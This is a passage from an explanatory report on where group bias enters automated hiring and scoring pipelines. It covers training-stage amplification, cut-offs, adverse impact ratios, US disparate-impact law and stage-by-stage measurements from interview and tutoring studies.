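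Tay and colleagues do allow for bias that arises in training, which they call *algorithm-training bias* and say can occur even when the data are unbiased. A developer might use word counts to score one group and facial movements to score another, or weight the same features differently for each group. Standardising the features separately for men and women also counts, because it applies a different formula to each sex. They attribute this bias to researchers' decisions or errors.

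They would call such a model biased even if it were equally accurate for both groups and left their averages unchanged, because it measures people by different standards. This definition is stricter than one based on the model's errors, and it can rule out a useful remedy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the opposite problem, *aggregation bias*, in which a developer uses one model for everyone even though some groups need a different one.

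Suppose men's openness shows only in the length of their answers, and women's only in the variety of their vocabulary. Suppose also that the two features are unrelated and that neither the features nor the ratings contain error. A linear model trained on a sample that is 80% men will give length a weight of 0.8 and vocabulary a weight of 0.2. Its scores will correlate with the ratings at 0.97 among men and 0.24 among women. Training on equal numbers of men and women would make both correlations 0.71, and training a separate model for each group would make both 1.

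Equally open men and women behave differently, but that difference is the same in all three cases. The cases differ in the sample or in the decision to train a single model, so this bias is better attributed to those factors than to behavioural expression.

### Training that overuses weak clues

A stronger test is to keep the data the same and change only the training procedure. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, did this for models that sort examples into two classes. By bias they mean predicting one class too often:

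bias amplification = share predicted to be in the class − share actually in it

This is not a difference between groups of people, but it can turn into one.

Some exaggeration of group differences is unavoidable if the goal is accuracy. If 75% of examples belong to one class and the average features of the two classes are only half a standard deviation apart, then by Leino and colleagues' formula the most accurate classifier assigns about 99% of examples to the larger class, because the features are rarely informative enough to outweigh the starting odds. The same happens within groups. If raters pass 75% of men and 25% of women, and the features reveal everyone's sex but otherwise separate suitable from unsuitable people this poorly, the most accurate model would pass about 99% of men and 1% of women.

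The rest comes from how the model learns. Leino and colleagues created data with two equally common classes, one strong clue for each, and 1,000 weak clues that all pointed to the same class. They trained a logistic regression by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. With too few examples, this method gave the weak clues too much weight, so together they made the model predict that class about 24 percentage points too often, a bias that the best possible classifier for these data would not have.

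More training data reduced the problem. So did using other methods to fit similar models to the same kind of data, which means the training procedure was part of the cause. Removing weak features often helped too. On a prostate cancer dataset, it cut the excess from 47 to 10 percentage points and raised accuracy from barely above chance to 90%, but on a colon cancer dataset it changed almost nothing.

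In an interview model, this could produce bias between men and women. If many features are weak signs of hireability and are also slightly more common among men, giving all of them too much weight would favour men. The risk is greatest when there are many features and few people, as in Booth and colleagues' pipeline. They used a random forest, which doesn't learn by gradient descent, but *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2024) found a related effect in random forests. As the researchers removed data, weak features gained importance relative to strong ones. The researchers did not test whether this biased the predictions.

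In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically how training choices affect the gap in prediction error between two groups. They compared the gap under one shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. The shared model could widen the gap even when the groups were the same size and no feature was misleading. This tended to happen when the model had more adjustable weights than training examples. A strong penalty on large weights, or stopping training early, kept the two gaps about equal.

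Sharing a model can also help the group with worse data. In one of their experiments, a network had to classify images of red and green digits, with 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones mislabelled. Separate models for the two colours differed considerably in accuracy, but a shared model was about equally accurate for both because what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green ones. The theory covers simplified linear models, so it is only a guide to what can happen in an interview system.

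Booth and colleagues can accept all of these results, because someone chose the training method, the penalty and the sample. In their diagram that person is a stakeholder, so the source of the bias is still upstream of the finished model. Tay and colleagues also blame researchers' decisions, but they classify those decisions under training. Black and Stoyanovich, in *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, a set of course readings, place Leino and colleagues' paper under "statistical modeling", a separate stage between preparing the data and testing the model. The dispute is largely about which agent or stage to blame for the same choices.

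Whether a fixed model is called a source of bias still matters in practice, because a developer who reads that it cannot be one may spend months checking microphones and raters when a different training penalty would have solved the problem. Retraining on the same data is usually much cheaper than collecting new ratings. If changing only the training procedure changes the group-dependent error, then training is one of the places where that error enters, whoever is responsible for it.

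### Bias amplification in recent models

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, measured amplification in the scoring of short science answers by eighth-graders in California. Human raters had given each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, and students still learning English got the top score less often than others. The researchers trained a small language model on 1% of the available training data for each of five questions, to imitate a test with few examples. They then measured how much the gap in top scores grew:

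growth in gap = (FP_others − FP_learners) + (FN_learners − FN_others)

FP is the share of a group's answers that the model wrongly gives the top score, and FN is the share that it wrongly denies the top score. The gap therefore grows if the model makes the first error more often for other students or the second more often for English learners. It grew on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or about 3% to 9% of the original gap.

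Wang and colleagues attribute the amplification to the scarcity of top answers by English learners. Training minimises the average error, and a group that contributes few examples has little effect on the average. To test a remedy, they added 20 more top answers by English learners, either real or artificial, to the training data for each question. Adding real answers reduced the amplification substantially on three questions, hardly changed it on one and increased it slightly on another. Adding artificial answers, which combined the content of other students' top answers with English learners' phrasing, reduced it on four of the five. Scarcity is probably part of the explanation. The unavoidable kind of amplification that Leino and colleagues describe may be another part, since a model that predicts conservatively will underpredict any rare score.

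A generative model's effect on groups can still change after training. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) increased or reduced bias in image generators by changing only the sampling settings, which control how the program turns random noise into a picture. Booth and colleagues' claim about deterministic models doesn't cover this result, but a language model that scores interviews may also sample its answers at random.

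The prompt can also affect group differences. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had five language models predict whether students would pass a course, using prompts that favoured either female or male students. In a mathematics dataset where female students passed more often, the prompt favouring them had an average effect of 0.246 on the study's bias score, compared with 0.095 for the prompt favouring male students. In a Portuguese-language dataset where male students passed more often, the prompt favouring male students had the larger effect in all five models. The prompts mainly made predictions more lenient for the favoured sex rather than harsher for the other.

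## The decision stage: from a score to a person selected or rejected

An applicant's score affects her only when someone acts on it. An employer may invite everyone above a cut-off, fill a fixed number of places from the top of the ranking, or hand the scores to a recruiter. This choice can change how many people from each group are selected, even if the earlier stages stay the same.

### Cut-offs, rankings and recruiters

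Errors in the scores have different effects under a fixed cut-off and under a top-k rule, which selects the k highest scorers. If an update to the speech recogniser lowers everyone's score by half a point, a fixed cut-off will reject more people, but a top-k shortlist will stay the same. If the update lowers only second-language speakers' scores, a fixed cut-off will reject more of them and leave everyone else's result unchanged. Under a top-k rule, every place they lose goes to a native speaker, so the gap widens because second-language speakers' selection rate falls and native speakers' rises.

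A recruiter may follow neither rule. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) cites research showing that people tend to depart from an algorithm's predictions and struggle to judge how good it is. A developer can check for bias at this step by comparing the recruiter's decisions about applicants with the same score, who would all get the same result under a cut-off. If she sees hundreds of applicants with a score of 5 and invites 60% of the men and 50% of the women, something besides the score is affecting her decisions. It could be a stereotype, or relevant experience on the men's résumés that the model never received.

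### One gap, three ratios

Suppose the scores in two groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and one group's average is 0.2 lower, so d is 0.2. If the cut-off is z above the higher group's average, the share of the lower group that passes is

1 − Φ(z + 0.2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table shows the results for three cut-offs. The adverse impact ratio is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's.

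| Higher group selected | z | Lower group selected | Difference in points | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 42.1% | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 6.9% | 3.1 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.58% | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The ratio falls because the lower group makes up its smallest share of people at the top of the scale. If the groups are the same size, the lower group has 98 people for every 100 from the higher group at the higher group's average score, but only 62 at the strictest cut-off.

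Meanwhile, the difference in percentage points shrinks. The total variation distance between the two sets of scores is 8 points, so by the data processing inequality no cut-off can make the selection rates differ by more than that, but the ratio of the rates has no such limit on how far it can fall. Although the scores never changed, a developer who tracks the ratio will think the bias got worse as the company became more selective, and one who tracks the difference will think it almost disappeared.

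The ratio is also a poor measure of the size of the gap in scores. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a d of 0.25 if the company selects half of the higher-scoring group, 0.12 if it selects a tenth and 0.08 if it selects one in a hundred.

The ratio also does not show where bias enters. The gap of 0.2 might reflect harsh raters, a poor speech recogniser or a real difference between the groups, and the table would be the same in each case. The ratio can fall below 1 even when both groups have the same average score. Suppose one group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the other's have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then 1 if the company selects half of the second group, 0.77 if it selects a tenth and 0.49 if it selects one in a hundred. Worse recordings of the first group could have this effect, because they narrow the spread of a calibrated model's scores.

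### How much the cut-off adds

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) separates the disparity already present in the scores from the disparity that a cut-off adds. In its simplest example, a company knows only each applicant's sex, and its staff used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model trained on these decisions gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company hires every man and no women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

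They call the change that the cut-off makes to a person's score the *margin complement*:

M = D − S

S is the predicted probability, and the decision D is 1 if S reaches the cut-off and 0 if not. The margin complement M is D − S. Each man scores 0.51 and is selected, so his M is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. Each woman scores 0.49 and is rejected, so hers is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. The gap in decisions between men and women (100 percentage points) is therefore the gap in average scores (2 points) plus the gap in average margin complements (98 points).

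This is consistent with the data processing inequality because everyone's sex could already be inferred from their score, so the total variation distance was 100 points before the company applied the cut-off. The old hiring process resembled a lottery with nearly equal odds, and the cut-off made each outcome certain. If the company hired each applicant with a probability equal to their score, the gap would stay at 2 points.

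Plecko and Bareinboim also divide each part of the gap by causal path. A direct effect comes from group membership itself. An indirect effect passes through something that group membership influences, such as education. A spurious effect comes from background factors that are associated with group membership but not caused by it, such as age.

Their longer example adds a PhD as a qualification, but their formulas fit a quality that varies continuously, so this version uses experience, with invented numbers. Women's experience is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and men's from 0.1 to 1.1. The predicted chance of being hired is 0.1 plus half the person's experience, plus another 0.04 if the person is a man. Women's scores average 0.35 and men's 0.44, and a cut-off of 0.5 selects 20% of women and 38% of men.

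If the women kept their own experience but received the men's extra 0.04, 28% of them would pass the cut-off. The direct effect is therefore 8 points, and the other 10 come from experience.

| Path | Gap in average score | Added by the cut-off | Gap in selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (sex) | 4 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| Indirect (experience) | 5 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Total | 9 points | 9 points | 18 points |

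The cut-off doubles both effects because each group's scores span only 0.5, with 2% of the group in every 0.01. Adding 0.04 to everyone's score therefore moves 8% of the group above the cut-off. If few people scored near the cut-off, the same 0.04 would change few decisions, and the cut-off could shrink the gap.

The decomposition raises the question of how much of the gap regulators should allow. US law lets employers use some criteria that disadvantage a group if the business needs them. Suppose this covers experience but not sex. The 8 direct points must then be removed. Under what Plecko and Bareinboim call *strong business necessity*, all 10 points due to experience may stay. Under *weak business necessity*, only the 5 of those points already in the scores may stay. The weak version would be hard to satisfy with an ordinary cut-off, which usually increases or reduces the part of the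 gap due to experience.

The method requires knowing the causal structure, and it assumes that no unrecorded factor distorts the relationships between group membership, the other variables and the outcome. The gap in the scores can be equated with the gap in the real outcome only if the predictions are the best possible from all the recorded variables, including group membership. The "true outcome" is also just whatever the labels record. In the hiring example, the labels record whom the staff hired before, so if the staff underrated women, the method treats that error as part of the true outcome.

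Using data from Broward County, Florida, Plecko and Bareinboim compared actual reoffending within two years with the risk scores that courts bought from the company Northpointe. Race had no statistically detectable direct effect on reoffending, but it did have one on the scores, so in this case a difference had appeared before anyone applied a cut-off. A cut-off at 50% risk then changed the differences markedly along all three paths, and a small minority of people accounted for the direct effect.

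They also used records from intensive care patients in Boston to predict who would die in hospital or stay longer than ten days, and selected the half at highest risk for closer monitoring. The direct effect made Black patients less likely than White patients to be selected, while the indirect and spurious effects made them more likely. The cut-off added to each difference. An adverse impact ratio would have merged these opposing effects into one number. The direct effect is the difference that remains after accounting for the recorded variables, so it may include differences in health that the records miss.

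### The modeller and the decision-maker

Scantamburlo and colleagues go further than separating the score from the cut-off. They argue that a prediction model cannot be unfair by itself, because only decisions affect people's lives. Their main example is a bank that earns α if a borrower repays, loses β if the borrower defaults and can earn γ by using the money elsewhere. It makes the most money by lending when the probability of repayment is above

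(β + γ) / (α + β)

If the bank earns 10 from a good loan, loses 90 on a bad one and has no other use for the money, the cut-off is 0.9. If higher interest rates raise its earnings on a good loan to 30, the cut-off falls to 0.75. The model is the same, but someone with an 80% chance of repaying now gets a loan. The groups' acceptance rates may change by different amounts, so a policy that was fair at one cut-off may be unfair at the other.

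The argument is convincing about fairness, but it doesn't apply to bias in the psychometric sense. A model that gives women lower scores than equally able men is biased before anyone uses it, and an employer who receives only the scores may be unable to correct the bias.

Scantamburlo and colleagues give the modeller a lot of responsibility. They distinguish a *prediction-modeler*, who tries to predict accurately, from a *decision-maker*, who chooses the goal, the cut-off and the standard of fairness. The two roles often belong to different departments or companies, so the paper lists the minimum that each must tell the other.

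| From | Always needed | Also needed for fairness between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The outcome to predict | Which groups to compare |
| Modeller | The model, its performance and a way to convert scores into probabilities | A separate conversion for each group, and how each group's probabilities are distributed |

The separate conversions matter because a score of 0.6 might mean a 60% chance of success in one group and 70% in another. A single cut-off would then treat people with equal prospects differently. The decision-maker can use the distributions to see what share of each group a cut-off would select. With the two normal distributions above, an employer who wanted to select 10% of each group would need cut-offs 0.2 apart. In the United States, however, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests based on race or sex.

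A modeller who supplies only "yes" or "no", without the probability, makes the decision-maker's task harder. Models trained for accuracy usually output "yes" at any probability above 0.5. A bank that requires a 0.9 probability of repayment would lose money on many of the loans approved at that lower threshold.

Choosing a formula for fairness also takes judgement. Suppose an employer wants the people it selects from each group to succeed at the same rate, and this rate is below one group's average. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite a proof that the optimal rule then meets this requirement by selecting that group's least promising applicants, those who score below a cut-off.

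### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in US employment practice, an adverse impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning of possible discrimination. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. If a selection procedure has an adverse impact, the guidelines require the employer to validate the procedure by showing that it is related to the job.

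The two normal distributions show how much the result depends on the cut-off. The company passes if it selects half of the higher group and fails if it selects fewer than about 36%. It could therefore comply by interviewing more people, without improving its assessment.

Small numbers can also make the ratio misleading. If a company selects two of ten men and one of ten women, the ratio is 0.5, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a test, the ratio is 0.92, which easily satisfies the rule, even though women fail five times as often. Neither satisfying nor failing the rule establishes whether a test is biased, and a failure may reflect a real difference between the groups.

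The rule rests on the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more can be illegal even without intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test that had little to do with the job. The Court held that Congress had aimed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

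*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) sets out the three current steps of a disparate-impact claim. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

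The first step is to identify where in the pipeline the disparity arises, which the ratio cannot reveal. An applicant who knows only that a company rejected her will struggle to show whether the speech recogniser, the model or the recruiter was responsible. The 1991 Act helps somewhat by letting a court treat the whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

Federal policy has opposed the disparate-impact doctrine since an executive order in April 2025. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC decided to stop investigations based on the doctrine. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argued that nearly every selection procedure affects some group more than others, so employers who fear liability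 will start making decisions based on race. In its view, a disparity matters only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, and tests are presumptively job-related.

Former leaders of federal equal employment agencies disagree. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible, and that the Office relies heavily on a concurring opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The dispute is about whether an unintended barrier is wrong in itself or is only possible evidence of a hidden motive. This matters greatly for automated hiring, because nobody intends a speech recogniser to misunderstand some accents more than others. On the Office's reading, such errors would probably be illegal only if the assessment had no plausible connection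 to the job.

The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the withdrawal would not bind other agencies that use the guidelines. Reports up to autumn 2026 did not mention a final rule.

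Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the statute. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that employers remain liable under federal, state and local laws. Experts interviewed in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) advised employers to keep analysing adverse impact and validating their tests. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Burrows puts the legal question as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" This question concerns the construct being measured, and a selection ratio can at most give a reason to ask it.

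### Four million applications

A ratio that covers too much can also hide disparities. In June 2026, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford presented an analysis of more than 4 million applications submitted for nearly 2,000 positions between 2018 and 2022. According to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, the applicants played games from the company Pymetrics that were meant to measure qualities such as focus and risk tolerance. Algorithms then sorted the applicants into "recommend" and "do not recommend".

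Across all applications, the algorithm's recommendations passed the four-fifths rule. But 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions where the algorithm recommended their group at less than 80% of the leading group's rate. If the algorithm had recommended all racial groups at the same rate, it would have recommended another 40,000 applications from Black and Asian candidates.

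The invented figures below show how the overall and separate results can differ in this way. Each group submits 100 applications, but Black applicants apply more often to the less selective job.

| | White applications | White applicants recommended | Black applications | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective job | 50 | 30 (60%) | 80 | 36 (45%) | 0.75 |
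| More selective job | 50 | 10 (20%) | 20 | 3 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 39 (39%) | 0.98 |

Both jobs fail the rule, yet the overall ratio is almost 1. The overall result can also look good if some jobs favour one group and other jobs favour another.

The Stanford figures measure differences in outcomes, not the share of applicants who suffered from biased algorithms. With nearly 2,000 positions, some ratios will fall below 0.8 by chance, especially where few people applied. The researchers do not know what caused the disparities, which could come from the games, the algorithms' training data or real differences in the qualities measured. If the differences were real, an employer would still have to ask whether those qualities matter for the job.

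The researchers also looked for people whom the algorithms rejected repeatedly. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received "do not recommend" every time, a larger share than would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The researchers call this *systemic rejection* and connect it to many employers' reliance on one vendor.

When employers share an algorithm, applying to several of them no longer protects a qualified candidate from being wrongly rejected by all of them. Suppose a qualified woman applies to three employers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, all three will reject her only 0.8% of the time. If they use the same score and the same cut-off, they will all reject her 20% of the time. If the error rate for qualified men is 10%, all three will reject a qualified man 0.1% of the time when errors are independent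 and 10% of the time when the algorithm is shared. Sharing it therefore increases the gap between the sexes from 0.7 to 10 percentage points. Each employer's own adverse impact ratio would stay the same, so it would not reveal the change.

However, some of the rejections beyond what fully independent decisions would produce may reflect the applicants themselves rather than the shared vendor, because ten employers with ten different methods would still tend to agree about very strong and very weak applicants. Comparing people who applied to ten employers with the same vendor to people who applied to ten with different vendors would help separate the vendor's effect from that of applicants' characteristics.

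### When decisions become training data

Hiring decisions can become the labels used to train later models, as in Plecko and Bareinboim's example, where the model learned from earlier hiring. Suppose the company retrains the model on the first round of automated decisions, in which it hired every man and no women. The new model gives women a score of 0 and men a score of 1, so the second round again selects every man and no women.

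In the second round, the gap in scores is 100 points, and the margin complement is zero for everyone because the cut-off no longer changes any score. The cut-off created 98 of those 100 points one round earlier, but a developer who applied the decomposition only to the second round would attribute the whole disparity to the "true outcome" and none of it to the cut-off.

Using job performance as the label avoids copying past decisions, but a company learns how people perform only if it hires them. Suppose 60% of applicants in both groups would do the job well, but the model estimates this probability at 60% for group a and 45% for group b. With a cut-off of 50%, the company hires only from group a. About 60% of those hires succeed, which seems to confirm the model, and the company never gets the data that would show its estimate for group b is too low.

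With a cut-off of 40%, the company would hire from both groups and find that 60% of group b also succeed. Retraining could then correct the error. Whether a loop preserves or removes a bias can therefore depend on the cut-off. Randomly hiring a few people from below the cut-off would also provide the missing evidence, but the company would then hire some people who the model predicts will fail.

Human labels can also become part of a loop. If recruiters see the model's score before they rate an interview, their ratings may move towards it. A later model trained on those ratings would then appear to match human judgement, but part of that match would come from the earlier model's scores.

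Feedback loops put the decision stage upstream of the labels used in later training, which complicates the rule that a source of bias lies at or upstream of the point where a developer observes it. The rule still works if the developer treats each round of training as a new set of stages, so that the first round's cut-off comes before the second round's labels. To do this, the developer needs a record of which labels came from people who had seen a score, which applicants earlier models rejected, and what cut-off applied at the time.

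## What measurements at successive stages have found

When a speech recogniser makes more errors for some applicants than for others, a group-blind scoring model can shrink that difference, pass it on or turn it into a larger gap in average scores. Only measurement can show which happens in a given system. Researchers have rarely measured one pipeline at several stages, and those who did reached different answers.

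### From ratings to a shortlist

Booth and colleagues compared women with men at the feature, prediction and decision stages of their video-interview pipeline. They left out the four non-binary students because there were too few to compare. At the feature stage they checked only that sex was not among the features, and they acknowledged that vocal pitch and other voice measurements often reveal it.

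They then compared the raters' judgements with the random forest's scores. In the table, the correlations are between ratings and scores, a negative d means women scored higher, and the last two columns give the adverse impact ratio for a shortlist of the top 10%.

| Quality | Correlation, women | Correlation, men | d in ratings | d in scores | Ratio from ratings | Ratio from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
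| Hireability | 0.43 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.37 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.34 | −0.61 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Extraversion | 0.42 | 0.54 | −0.09 | −0.49 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.27 | −0.13 | −0.39 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.39 | 0.43 | −0.06 | −0.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Agreeableness | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.22 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Emotional stability | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

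For hireability, the model was almost equally accurate for both sexes, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that the gap in women's favour grew from 0.11 in the ratings to 0.37 in the model's scores. The raters' top 10% contained equal shares of women and men, while the model's top 10% had an adverse impact ratio of 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

The fall in the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Booth and colleagues give selection rates but no counts and no significance test, so the following calculation is a reconstruction and not theirs. Their percentages imply about 318 women and 189 men. A shortlist of 51 people matches their figures if the ratings select 32 women and 19 men, and the scores select 36 women and 15 men. The whole drop from 1.0 to 0.70 comes from four places. The usual test for a difference between two rates gives

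z = (36/318 − 15/189) / √[0.101 × 0.899 × (1/318 + 1/189)] ≈ 1.2

where 0.101 is the selection rate for both sexes together. If sex made no difference to selection, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. Had two of the women's places gone to men, the ratio would have been 0.84 and the shortlist would have passed.

The change in the averages is better established because it uses all 507 people. The observed change in d was 0.26, with a standard error of about 0.10 given the correlation of 0.43 between ratings and scores. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.37 would put about 39 women and 12 men on the shortlist, for a ratio of about 0.5. With only 51 places, the model's real effect on who gets shortlisted could be larger than the study found, or there could be none.

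For conscientiousness, by contrast, much of the disparity was already in the ratings. By the same reconstruction, the raters' top 10% had 42 women and 9 men, and the model's had 47 women and 4 men. A model that copied the ratings perfectly would still have a ratio of 0.36. Measurements taken after the ratings can't show whether the disparity in them is real.

The model predicted extraversion best, but the gap also grew most for that quality, from 0.09 to 0.49. For perceived intelligence, d rose from 0.06 to 0.29 while the ratio stayed at 0.64, so a developer who checked only the shortlist would have missed the change. The agreeableness scores had almost no relation to the ratings, and Booth and colleagues consider the scores' invalidity a bigger problem than any bias. Even so, women's scores averaged 0.22 standard deviations higher than men's, so the model had apparently picked up some information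 about sex.

In all seven cases the gap in the scores was larger than the gap in the ratings and pointed the same way, even for emotional stability, the only quality on which men had the higher average. Some widening is expected, since a calibrated model raises d to roughly d/r. With the average correlation within each sex, this rule gives 0.39 for openness, which matches what Booth and colleagues observed. It gives about 0.25 for hireability, so it could explain just over half of the increase. For extraversion it gives only 0.19, compared with the observed 0.49, which suggests that something else contributed, perhaps traces of sex in the voice measurements. This evidence is weak, because each d in the ratings has a standard error of about 0.09, and dividing by r more than doubles it.

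Random disagreement among the raters explains less. Their averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.67, so about a third of the variation in them was noise. Noise widens the spread of the ratings, which lowers their d. Without it, the hireability gap in the ratings would have been about 0.13 instead of 0.11.

Booth and colleagues also flagged differences in accuracy between the sexes, chiefly 0.12 for extraversion and 0.11 for conscientiousness. In a sample of this size, chance could plausibly explain a difference of less than about 0.15 between two such correlations. They admit that these figures are hard to interpret alone, and suggest rerunning the pipeline with small changes to see how the measures respond. Their study had only one version of each step, so it can't show whether the IBM speech recogniser, for example, contributed to the gaps.

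### Biased transcripts, unbiased interview scores

Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested the transcription step directly. Hickman and his co-author Louis Tay had also worked on the earlier study. The team took two samples of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, and transcribed each interview with one human method and four automatic ones. They then trained and tested scoring models on each kind of transcript.

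Hickman and colleagues kept the answers constant and changed only the transcription. They compared how accurately commercial speech recognisers transcribed people who spoke English as a second language and other speakers, people of colour and White people, Black people and White people, and men and women. The recognisers were less accurate for one group in nearly every comparison, though the size of the difference varied by service.

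Hickman and colleagues checked the interview scores for the same two signs of bias as the earlier study, differences in correlation and changes in the gap between groups. The biased transcripts did not lead to meaningful bias in the scores on either measure.

This is the most direct evidence available on whether transcription bias spreads in automated interviews, and it is reassuring, though it does not rule out small effects. A subgroup making up 10% of the smaller sample would have about 41 people, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in their average score could be due to chance. The models were also trained on the same kind of transcript they later scored, so the result may not hold for a company that switches to another recogniser without retraining its model.

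### Tutors whose lead disappeared

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria* that transcription errors did spread in another system. The system analyses how tutors talk while teaching mathematics online to small groups of ninth-graders, mostly in low-income American schools. OpenAI's Whisper software transcribes the tutor's speech. A language model then checks each utterance for six "talk moves" that help students learn, such as asking them to explain their reasoning. The tutor's coach receives a summary of how often each one occurred.

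Ezema and colleagues compared 18 Black tutors with 16 white tutors. They matched utterances on the tutor's pronouns and approximate age, utterance length and sound quality, so that differences in these would not be mistaken for effects of race. Whisper's error rate, on a measure capped at 100%, was 31% for Black tutors and 24% for white tutors.

The difference between Black and white tutors seems to come from how they sounded, as in Koenecke and colleagues' study of older recognisers. It persisted across 3,042 pairs of short phrases in which a Black tutor and a white tutor said the same words. GPT-2, an older language model, predicted the Black tutors' wording slightly better than the white tutors', so unusual wording does not seem to explain the difference. GPT-2 is only a stand-in for Whisper's own language component, which cannot be accessed separately.

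The classifier then labelled talk moves in both the human transcripts and Whisper's. The ground truth was the set of labels experts had already assigned using the human transcripts. The table gives the share of utterances with at least one talk move.

| Source of the count | White tutors | Black tutors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 23.3% | 27.1% | 3.8 points |
| Classifier with human transcripts | 22.2% | 25.5% | 3.3 points |
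| Classifier with Whisper transcripts | 19.8% | 20.2% | 0.4 points |

The classifier preserved most of the Black tutors' lead when it used human transcripts, but the lead almost vanished when it used Whisper's. The count from Whisper's transcripts was a quarter below the experts' figure for Black tutors and only 15% below it for white tutors. A developer who compared the two groups' final figures might well conclude that the system was unbiased. Those figures satisfy independence almost exactly, but only because the errors cancelled the Black tutors' lead.

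Ezema and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed talk moves and false alarms. Switching from human to Whisper transcripts lowered the score by 0.15 for Black tutors (from 0.66 to 0.51) and by 0.10 for white tutors (from 0.64 to 0.54). In a separate analysis, the odds of a wrong classification with Whisper transcripts were 1.50 times as high for Black tutors as for white tutors, a statistically significant difference. With human transcripts, the odds were 1.31 times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant.

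Ezema and colleagues take this as a sign that the transcripts introduced the bias. However, the fact that one result is significant and the other isn't doesn't establish that the two differ, and 1.50 is not far from 1.31. It is also uncertain whether the Black tutors' lead would hold among tutors in general, because the labelled utterances came from only 13 tutors in each group and the difference in the experts' counts fell just short of significance.

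An attempt to repair the recogniser gives better evidence. Ezema and colleagues trained Whisper further on about 8,000 utterances each from Black and white tutors. Its word error rate on the labelled utterances fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors. The classifier's F1 score then rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors. Since the classifier itself had not changed, the recogniser's errors must have caused at least some of its mistakes on Black tutors' speech.

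After the repair, the odds of a wrong classification were still 1.39 times as high for Black tutors. That is close to the 1.31 for human transcripts, so even a perfect recogniser might not remove much more of the difference. The remaining difference could come from the classifier or from the utterances. For example, Black tutors used more talk moves, and utterances with talk moves may be harder to classify.

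Training the classifier on both human and Whisper transcripts was meant to make it more tolerant of errors. With Whisper's transcripts, this closed the gap between Black and white tutors, but mainly by lowering the white tutors' F1 score from 0.54 to 0.51. The Black tutors' score rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

### Why errors fade in one pipeline and not in another

The tutoring system judged utterances that lasted 3.4 seconds on average, whereas an interview usually provides several minutes of speech for each judgement. If a recogniser drops the word "why" from "Why is the slope increasing?", the classifier has little evidence that the tutor asked for reasoning. An applicant who describes herself as organised will probably give several signs of it, and the recogniser is unlikely to miss them all.

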